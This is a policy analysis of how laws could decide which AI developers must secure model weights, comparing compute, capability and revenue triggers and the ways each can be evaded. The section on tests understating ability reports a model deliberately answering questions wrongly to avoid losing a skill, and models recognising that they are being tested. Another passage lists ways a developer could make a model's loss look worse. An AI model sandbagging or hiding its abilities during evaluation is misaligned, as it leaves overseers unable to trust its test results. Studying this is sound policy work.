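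Projecting far below today's largest runs is riskier still. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses improvements that help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a technique cuts the compute needed by about 10 per cent at 10^20 FLOP and by three-quarters at 10^25. Dividing by six every year assumes that every gain carries over to smaller runs, and some won't.

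The proposed fix is to lower the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about 15 months of progress. To keep pace, the legislature would have to reach 2.8×10^24 within two years of starting at 10^26. At the prices in the previous section, a run of that size costs less than $1 million, which many university groups could afford, though none of them could afford SL4. Better algorithms also help publishers of open-weight models, which eases the problem somewhat, because once they release a comparable model, the threshold no longer needs to keep falling to cover that capability.

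### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with little change to its pre-training. If a threshold counts only pre-training compute, a developer can therefore stay below it and still build a capable model by applying very heavy reinforcement learning to a modest base model. Kaplan expects labs to do this if they agree to limit pre-training, and thinks it would be the more dangerous path, because intense optimisation magnifies any mistake in how a training task assigns rewards.

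California uses cumulative counting, which adds the later stages of training to the total. This is easy to do because developers already have the logs. But it counts an operation of reinforcement learning the same as an operation of pre-training, even though reinforcement learning may add much more of the capability a thief wants. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations of pre-training and slightly fewer of reinforcement learning would fall below a 10^26 threshold, yet it might be more capable than a model that used 1.5×10^26 operations on pre-training alone.

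A model can also gain ability after training, by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or by attempting a problem many times. Suppose a stolen model finds a working software exploit in 5 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. The attacker can run each exploit to find one that works.

No existing threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. The hundredfold gap is an illustration, and the real gap surely varies by task. The EU's threshold refers to the "cumulative compute" used for training, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that covering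 reasoning models would stretch those words quite far. The European Commission can still decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk.

Some researchers want to regulate the running of models as well as their training. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, as a state that had stolen the weights would. These controls therefore do little for a security mandate. It would be more useful to test the model before deciding how well to protect it, allowing it as much compute per answer as a state would. Such a test would be expensive, and using it would replace the compute threshold with a capability trigger.

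### Distillation

A distilled model, or "student", acquires much of the ability of its "teacher" for a fraction of the compute, and counting only the student's training operations leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation is common. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to labs distilling ever-better frontier models into "mini" versions.

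One fix is to add the teacher's compute to the student's. A company can easily do this with its own models, but it is much harder when the teacher is a competitor's model, whose training compute is probably secret. The fix would also cover too many models. If the large lab distilled its 3×10^26 flagship into a model small enough for a phone, the phone model would count as a 3×10^26 model.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, had a separate clause covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That minimum would have exempted the phone model and most academic work. But the clause had a serious weakness, because the original model had to exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. The act would not have covered a model distilled from one of the Claude models below that threshold.

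The clause would also have been hard to enforce. It applied only if the student had similar capabilities to the teacher, so someone would have had to test both models. A regulator would have needed records of the training data, which can be ambiguous because text scraped from the web now includes a lot of model output collected unintentionally.

New York's legislature removed its act's clause on distilled models in March 2026, probably just to match California's act, which has no such clause. The removal is therefore weak evidence about whether such a clause could work. Losing it matters little for a disclosure law, but a security mandate would need a replacement, because a thief would also want a good distilled model.

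### Reuse, expansion and fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos, whose analysis Ansari summarises, identified four ways to get frontier capabilities below a training threshold. Heavy use of compute on answers is one of them. The others all start from a model that already exists:

- Fine-tuning: the developer takes a smaller pre-trained model and trains it further for the abilities it wants.
- Reusing components: it builds trained parts of existing models, such as an image encoder, into a new one.
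- Model expansion: it copies the weights of a small trained model into a larger network and continues from there, so that the larger model does not start from nothing.

All three are ordinary engineering practices, and a developer might use any of them without thinking about the law. They keep a capable model below a threshold only if the compute count restarts with each new model. The rule from the previous section fixes this by counting all the compute that shaped the weights, no matter who ran it.

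That rule would burden people who build on public models. Suppose a university downloads the open-weight lab's model, trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, and adds 10^22 of its own. The total is above 10^26, so the university must guard a slightly altered copy of something anyone can download. A minimum amount of new compute would avoid this. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, which here would be about 6.7×10^25. A firm could therefore add 6×10^25 and stay outside the mandate, even though that is more than the large lab used to train its smaller model. A tenth, or 2×10^25, would be a better minimum for a security mandate, though it would lead to a few more disputes over how much compute the original model used.

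### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also train above the threshold and hope to avoid detection. Large data centres are easy to find from their power use and satellite images, so the developer would have to divide the work among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated this under harsh conditions. The developer had two years, and each site had a consumer internet connection of 100 megabits a second and the computing power of at most 16 H100 chips.

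The simulation uses a family of methods called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes. This requires sending far less data between sites than ordinary training does. However, the copies drift apart, and averaging many diverging copies wastes much of the work. This was the biggest loss in most of the large runs Rahman modelled, leaving between 15 and 90 per cent of the compute effective. Small sites also have little memory, so the developer has to train too small a model for far too long. The last column below accounts for both problems by giving the size of an efficient, centralised run that would produce an equally good model.

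| Target compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent centralised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8×10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 |

Rahman concludes that developers could evade the EU and California thresholds for $31 million and $3.8 billion respectively. Those sums would buy enough operations to cross the thresholds, but the last column shows that the resulting models would be weaker than the operation counts suggest. A developer that spent $3.8 billion to evade California's threshold would get a model it could have trained openly with 2.1×10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The same is true of a developer that used 34 sites to evade the EU threshold. Evasion is much more effective against the 10^24 limit in a proposed international agreement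 that Rahman also considers, where two sites are enough. Larger sites would waste less computation, and neither the EU nor California limits their size, so these figures are a pessimistic case for the evader.

In the 34-site run, every site holds a full set of weights behind a consumer internet connection. A firm that trained this way to avoid the security mandate would also be making it possible to steal the weights from any of 34 places.

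The law should count operations at all sites together. To find the sites, Rahman recommends registering clusters above a set amount of computing power or memory, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. Registration at 16 H100s would cover even small clusters, since that is only two standard servers. That makes sense for a treaty that bans large training runs. A domestic security mandate has less need for it, because it mostly deals with companies that sell or publish their models and can't easily hide that they have them.

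### Specialised biology models

Biology models are below general thresholds simply because they are small. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the American threshold. A model that only has to learn the patterns in proteins needs much less compute than one that has to learn law, programming and a hundred languages.

The EU's rule would miss such a model at any size, because it covers only general-purpose models, those able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The separate 10^23 threshold in President Biden's order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, would catch it. But a run of 10^23 costs about $30,000 at current prices, so the threshold would also cover ordinary academic projects, most of them harmless. And because the order says "mainly", a developer could avoid the threshold by mixing in enough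 other data to bring the biological share below half. Such a threshold is probably worth having as a trigger for a short review by biologists, since it would take little effort to apply, but it can't justify SL4 without that review.

### Hooker's critique, two years on

Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In Ansari's summary, Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Hooker also thought thresholds were shortsighted because they ignore the ability a model gains from how people use it.

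Events soon supported the claim about use. OpenAI released its first reasoning model within months, and models now routinely reason at length before answering. The claim about stability also holds up if the sixfold estimate is even roughly right, because a fixed compute threshold would then correspond to very different capabilities two years later.

A new model often outperforms a larger one from an earlier generation, but size still helps within one company's current range. For example, 机器之心 describes Fable 5.2 as having a larger pre-trained base than Opus 5.5, and Fable scores higher on Anthropic's own capability index. A compute threshold can therefore still pick out the strongest models at a given time, which is roughly what its defenders want from a first filter.

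Pre-training has kept improving, although Caputo cited growing evidence in January 2025 that it had little room left to improve. The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. Reinforcement learning added further gains. Compute thresholds still missed capable models because so much of the improvement came from better methods.

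Lawmakers took little notice of Hooker. California, New York and Illinois all settled on 10^26 after the essay appeared.

### The large lab, the efficient lab and the biology group

The table applies the main fixes to three of the invented developers. It leaves out the large lab's flagship model, which every general compute threshold covers.

| Rule | Large lab's smaller model (5×10^25) | Efficient lab (2×10^25) | Biology group (10^24) |
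|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26, model by model | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 10^26, whole developer | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| 10^25, model by model | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| New York's original distillation clause | Depends on the teacher | Depends on the teacher | Missed |
| 10^23 for biology models | Missed | Missed | Covered |

For the large lab, the best fix is for the mandate to cover the whole developer. The lab must already build secure facilities for its flagship model, and moving a second model into them costs comparatively little.

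The efficient lab is a harder case. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, 2×10^25 operations achieve what took 1.2×10^26 a year ago, so the lab needs no secret breakthrough to match last year's best model. A 10^25 threshold covers the lab, but also the large company with its unremarkable model. New York's clause could have covered the lab without covering the company, if the company trained its model from scratch. But the costs would have been close to the act's limits. At today's prices, the lab's run costs about $6 million, barely over the clause's $5 million minimum, and even a 3×10^26 teacher would cost around $90 million, short of the $100 million the act required. At next year's prices, the lab's run would fall below the minimum too.

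Only the biology threshold covers the biology group, whose training run cost perhaps $300,000. Ordering the group to spend $200 million a year on security would end the project. If reviewers found the model dangerous enough to protect, someone else would have to hold its weights.

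## Triggers based on what a model can do

Reviewers who ordered protection for the biology group's model because it could help someone cause great harm would be applying a capability trigger. This kind of trigger depends on what tests show, or the law presumes, that a model can do. At least three different tests could serve as one:

- A danger test checks whether the model gives real help with a specific harm, such as making a biological weapon or running a serious cyberattack. AI companies use danger tests in their own safety frameworks.
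- A relative test compares the model with the best models of the day. The EU AI Act contains one.
- A general score measures overall ability, either from many benchmarks combined or from the model's loss in training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on loss in November 2026.

### Danger tests in company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine include capability thresholds and eleven include commitments to secure model weights. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have appropriate security controls in place while still developing the model.

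Developers can measure this kind of help with an uplift trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a version in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links such results to security requirements. The 2025 version set a threshold called CBRN-3, which a model crossed if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

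On 22 May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to its new model Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model was over the threshold. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who had the model with its safeguards removed scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not treat this as proof of a dangerous ability, but it could not rule one out, although it had done so for all its earlier models. It also ruled one out for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, and kept that model at the lower level.

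The ASL-3 security standard had more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave. It was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not a state operation aimed at Anthropic. That is roughly RAND's SL3. About a week before moving to ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

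A company can change its own safety policy whenever it likes. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote all of its policy. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry, and drops the earlier promise to stop training if the required safeguards are not ready. It still ties ASL-3 protections to models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, and has a higher threshold for help with new ones.

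Current laws leave developers much of this discretion. California requires large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use but lets them choose the thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice is somewhat stricter. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, so they have to decide in advance what would count as more dangerous. A security mandate would have to go further and set the threshold itself.

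### The American order of June 2026

The US government also has a danger test, but it has not made the test public. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order creates the category "covered frontier model" and leaves its definition to a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It gave them 60 days to build a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model is covered.

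The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, working with officials from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. How voluntary the review is in practice is disputed. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

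The agencies met their deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and that the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models were covered. The public knows only that the criteria concern advanced cyber capabilities. They could set a fixed level of skill or compare each new model with existing ones.

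Keeping the threshold secret stops developers from training models to fall just below it. But a security mandate would require some firms to rebuild their data centres, and they can't plan for that if they learn the threshold only when the NSA contacts them. It would be better to publish the abilities that trigger the duty and keep only the test questions secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already hold defence contracts, have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers.

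### The European comparison with the best models

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model with such capabilities as posing systemic risk, which brings it under the Act's security duty. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, so capability is formally the trigger.

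The European Commission can therefore designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include:

- the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example;
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and how easily it learns new tasks;
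- the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

A provider whose model is above the 10^25 threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, or designates a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. There seem to be no well-known designations below the threshold or rebuttals above it so far, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties only in August 2026.

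This design is attractive for a security mandate because it is flexible. The Commission could cover a Claude model trained with little compute without waiting for the legislature to change a compute threshold. But several of the Annex XIII criteria have little to do with theft. A model with 10,000 business customers matters to the European economy, but its weights may be no more dangerous if stolen than those of a model with no business customers.

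The standard for comparison also rises as the best models improve, so a developer could argue for dropping a model's protection once better ones appear, as it could under a compute threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run. The definition can also cover too much, because the best available models would meet it even if they were harmless.

### General scores and training loss

A regulator could set the trigger at a fixed point on a general scale, which would avoid having to choose specific dangers or rely on a moving comparison. One candidate is pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed comparing developers by perplexity, another way of expressing loss, and basing shared safety standards on it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).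 He wants labs to adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His plan is for slowing development, but a mandate could use the same measure as a trigger.

Loss has some advantages over benchmarks. It reflects a broad range of abilities in a single number, and it does not hit a ceiling as benchmarks do when models answer nearly every question correctly. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, well before they have a finished model to test.

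Kaplan replied in December 2026 with data that make loss look much weaker as a trigger. The table compares each model's pretraining loss (lower is better) with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. 机器之心 reported these figures from Kaplan's charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
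|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own data, which for OpenAI is code from its own codebase. But even models from the same company with almost the same loss differ by 10 to 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A trigger at a loss of 0.88 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model.

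Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A very low loss is therefore a good reason for a mandate to cover a model, but there is no reason to exempt a model because its loss is mediocre.

A loss threshold would also be hard to set. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A threshold 0.05 below the best current model's loss would have been more than two years away at the old pace, but is about four months away at the new one. Capability scores did not speed up as much, so a given drop in loss no longer corresponds to the same gain in ability.

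A developer can also easily make a model's loss look worse. 机器之心 lists some of Kaplan's examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or measuring loss on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to make the finished product worse, and customers don't buy a model for its loss. A low score on a capability index is harder to fake, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an audit can catch the lie.

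An index is therefore a better trigger than loss, but a law couldn't adopt Anthropic's as it stands. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes about the research group, Anthropic's internal index relies mostly on the company's own benchmarks, and its scores don't match Epoch AI's public ones. A public body would have to maintain the scale and replace old benchmarks without shifting existing scores. It would also have to set the score at which a model becomes worth protecting from a state, and the data don't show what that score should be.

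### Whether capability tracks danger

Capability triggers rest mainly on the premise that capability tracks the harm from a theft, *H*, better than training compute does. This seems right, because a thief wants a model for what it can do, regardless of how much compute went into training it. A capability trigger also covers distilled models, efficient models and models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, without separate rules for each.

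A general score is still a proxy for *H*, since a model may write excellent legal briefs and be poor at finding software flaws. A danger test comes closer to *H*, but only for the dangers on its list. The American order covers only cyber capabilities. A rival state might value a model mainly because it speeds up AI research, and a mandate that tested only for weapons and hacking would miss that model. ARI's list for federal law is broader and includes automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

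Danger tests also differ in the baseline they use. OpenAI measures help in biology relative to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it relative to a world without generative AI. Those baselines are suited to testing whether AI has made an attack easier. A security mandate should be based on how much a theft would add to what attackers can already get, and a 2021 baseline leaves out every open-weight model published since. Suppose a novice succeeds 10 per cent of the time with 2021 tools, 28 per cent with the best free model and 30 per cent with the model under test. The model triples the success rate against the 2021 baseline, but stealing it adds only two percentage points over the free model. As ordinary models improve, a fixed baseline would cover more developers whose weights would give attackers little they couldn't already get.

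### Testing before there is a model

A compute threshold can apply before training starts, but a regulator can't test a model until it exists. If a bad test result triggers the duty to build SL4 storage, the weights may spend a year or more under weaker protection while the developer builds it. Testing just before release would start that process even later, when the developer may already have a model that outscores its public ones. The unreleased November model in Kaplan's charts scores 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for the best public Claude model.

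The reply is to forecast what a model will be able to do. Developers can predict a model's loss quite well from much smaller training runs, and Kaplan considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Training after that stage is harder to account for. A forecast based on loss that ignored the planned reinforcement learning would have put o3 close to GPT-4o, 22 points too low.

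A security mandate needs only a rough forecast of whether the next model could plausibly cross a danger threshold, and the previous model is a good guide to that. If a developer's current model falls just short of the threshold and the next will have more training or better methods, the law can presume that the next one will cross it. The developer would then know about the presumption before training starts, although this doesn't settle what it must do during training.

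### When tests understate ability

A test for dangerous capabilities works only if the evaluator sees what the model can really do. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, argued in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" to play the role companies and governments expected of them.

The clearest measured problem is that evaluators stop tests too early. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests in which AI agents could use far more computation on each task. One test, a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

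A larger token budget greatly improves the results of frontier models. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. For narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a test with a fixed budget most understates the abilities of the models that matter most for a mandate.

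A thief has little reason to stop a stolen model early, because running it costs so little. At RAND's running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, 30 million tokens cost less than $150. Today's largest models may cost several times that to run, but this would still be trivial for a state. Testing with similarly large token budgets would not be a great burden on a regulator either. Running 100 tasks ten times each at 50 million tokens per run uses 50 billion tokens, which would cost up to $250,000 at the same price. That is a lot for a test, but very little compared with $200 million a year for security.

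AISI wants evaluators to report how the score rises with the computing budget, and it is working on ways to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. If the score is still rising when the test ends, a regulator should treat it as a minimum. Tests may understate a model's ability less outside hacking, because extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. AISI found that every model's score on a set of health questions levelled off within the usual budget. Scores for advice on laboratory work might level off in the same way, but AISI did not test that.

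A model can also do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2024, the research group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic questions along with documents indicating that a high score would lead developers to remove the skill. The model deliberately answered more of them wrongly. Models don't appear to have become less likely to recognise tests. 机器之心 reports that, among four recent Claude models Anthropic compared, Fable 5.2 had the highest score for awareness of being evaluated. That audit looked at misbehaviour, so it isn't direct evidence of hidden skill, but it means evaluators can't assume a model will mistake a test for real work. They can train the model briefly on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to hold back, or disguise the test as ordinary use, but neither method is certain to work.

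### The incentive not to look

A developer has reasons to want its model to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who prefer triggers based on the firm, object that if finding a dangerous capability creates a duty, developers have a reason not to look for one.

The more a duty costs, the stronger the incentive to avoid thorough testing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a thorough test would find a dangerous ability, and that the finding would require it to spend $200 million a year on security. The thorough test then has an expected cost of 0.3 × $200 million = $60 million a year, while a quick test that finds nothing costs almost nothing. Under a disclosure law, the same finding would only add a chapter to a document, so the incentive is too small to matter much.

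Developers have more reason to score low on tests of dangerous abilities than on general tests. They want high scores on coding and mathematics because customers compare them, but customers don't choose a model for its ability to help with anthrax. This incentive has one good effect, since a developer may leave dangerous biology out of the training data and so make the model less capable. It becomes a problem when a developer keeps the ability and tests for it badly.

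Outside evaluators can help. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who can test unreleased models. ARI proposes that government examiners inspect developers as well as test their models, arguing that an inspection can reveal that a developer never ran an evaluation. The examiners would need enough staff and computing power to run long tests. They would also need a legal right to enter, because a developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave.

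A presumption of coverage gives developers a reason to test. The law treats a model as dangerous until a test clears it, so a developer that doesn't test stays covered. With the same numbers, the developer has a 70 per cent chance of being cleared, so the test now has an expected benefit of 0.7 × $200 million = $140 million a year. Anthropic followed a voluntary version of this rule in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out the danger.

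Under this presumption, though, a developer benefits from any test that clears its model, even a weak one. The evaluator, not the developer, should therefore set the token budget and decide when the evidence is good enough. The law also has to specify which models it presumes dangerous, based on something a regulator can know before testing. If it presumed every model dangerous, thousands of harmless ones would have to wait for a test.

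### The efficient lab, the large company and the biology group

A test of what their models can do might separate the efficient lab from the large company, which no compute threshold could.

| Trigger | Efficient lab | Large company | Biology group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger test, 2021 baseline | Probably covered | Possibly covered | Covered if dangerous |
| Danger test, baseline of freely available models | Depends on what others have published | Not covered | Covered if dangerous |
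| EU rule | Covered unless it rebuts | Covered unless it rebuts | Not covered |
| Order of June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered |
| General score set at last year's best | Covered | Not covered | Has no score |
| Pretraining loss | Possibly missed | Probably not covered | Has no comparable loss |

The efficient lab's model matches the best models of 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that a model it released in May 2025 would give dangerous help with weapons, so a danger test with a 2021 baseline would probably cover the lab. Only the test with the up-to-date baseline depends on whether anyone has published an equally capable model. The European rule presumes that the lab's model poses systemic risk, but the lab could fairly argue against this because it is a year behind the frontier, even if nobody has published anything comparable and a thief would gain a great deal.

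Under most of these tests, the large company would have to pay perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars for an evaluation and could then avoid $200 million a year in security costs. The exception is the test with a 2021 baseline. An unremarkable model of late 2026 may give a novice more help than anything available in 2021, in which case the company would have to guard it even though thieves could download an equally capable model for free.

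Only a danger test would cover the biology group's model. The European rule leaves it out, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, and the American order concerns hacking. But the usual uplift trial, in which a novice asks a chatbot for help, would find nothing, because the group's model doesn't answer questions. Evaluators would have to give it to trained biologists and see whether they could design something they otherwise couldn't. This method is less developed, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, acknowledges in its framework that there has been less research on evaluating biological design tools. The test might also be dangerous, since success would mean that the evaluators had designed a worse pathogen. They would probably have to use harmless stand-ins and infer how the model would perform on real pathogens.

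## Triggers based on revenue or spending

An entity trigger depends on the firm, usually on its revenue or research budget, rather than on any one model. A regulator can apply it without testing models, and a firm knows its previous year's revenue before it starts a training run.

California already uses an entity trigger to determine which developers must write about security. *California SB 53*, a compliance guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins, sets out the act's two tiers. Any firm that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework, which has to cover the protection of unreleased weights. The invented start-up has no revenue, so it wouldn't have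 to disclose how it protects a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP.

### Four ways to count the money

Laws and bills have based triggers on at least four measures: total revenue, revenue from AI, spending on AI research or computing, and the cost of a single training run. These are easy to confuse, and the choice among them can determine whether a firm is covered.

A firm's total revenue includes sales unrelated to AI. New York and Illinois both adopted California's $500 million revenue test, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the Illinois law as closely aligned with the other two states' laws. A draft in the US House of Representatives also has a revenue floor.

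Massachusetts has considered two versions. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*, a draft from July 2026, sets the threshold at $500 million of total revenue. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, proposed in the state's House, would have covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in "AI-derived revenue" or more than $1 billion of spending on AI research and development. The amendment defines neither term, so a social network that uses AI to choose advertisements could argue that all of its revenue comes from AI, or almost none. Neither version is law. The House passed a bill without provisions on frontier AI, the Senate passed one that has them, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.

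California may switch its trigger from revenue to spending. A new bill, AB 1, would apply its strictest duties to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, states that these firms have the resources to comply.

The cost of a training run is a property of the model, even though the law expresses it in dollars. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model above 10^26 FLOP only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost condition because computing was getting cheaper, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone would eventually have covered far more than frontier models (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

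The result of a cost test depends heavily on the price the developer uses for compute. At the falling prices used in earlier sections, the large lab's flagship, at 3×10^26 operations, costs about $90 million to train, so it would have fallen below SB 1047's $100 million threshold. If the lab has to value its chips at a rental price of $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 70 million chip-hours, and costs about $140 million. The flagship uses three times as much compute, so it costs about $420 million, well above the threshold. SB 1047 sensibly specified average cloud prices, but it left the developer to assess them.

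A fixed dollar threshold also automatically raises the amount of compute a model can use before it is covered. If the price of computing halves every 2.1 years, $100 million buys almost four times as much computing after four years. This limits the number of covered models but, like a relative compute threshold, it can stop covering models that would still be dangerous if stolen.

### Whose money counts

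The state revenue tests add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. The Massachusetts amendment defines an affiliate as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. This definition includes the developer's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies.

When xAI trained Grok 3, Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the social network X, which took in billions of dollars a year, mostly from advertising. If SB 53 had been in force then, X's revenue would have made xAI a large developer regardless of how much xAI itself earned.

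The test leaves out the revenue of investors that don't control the developer. If a company with $50 billion in revenue owns a fifth of a start-up but can't direct it, the test counts only the start-up's own revenue. The amendment doesn't define control. US banking law treats ownership of 25 per cent of a class of voting shares as control, and a security mandate would need a similar figure, because many AI start-ups have a much richer company among their investors.

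### The case for covering firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI law to cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. They compare AI companies to banks. Much of financial regulation applies to the bank as a whole, because a failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. The law can regulate drugs one by one because what a drugmaker does later doesn't usually make a drug that has already left the factory riskier.

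This comparison fits weights well, because the same file can be safe one week and exposed the next, depending on who has access to it and whether anyone is checking the logs. In the rule from the first section, the chance of theft, *p*₀, depends mostly on the firm, while the harm, *H*, depends mostly on the model. That is a good reason to write security duties for whole firms, but not to let a firm's size decide whether it has those duties.

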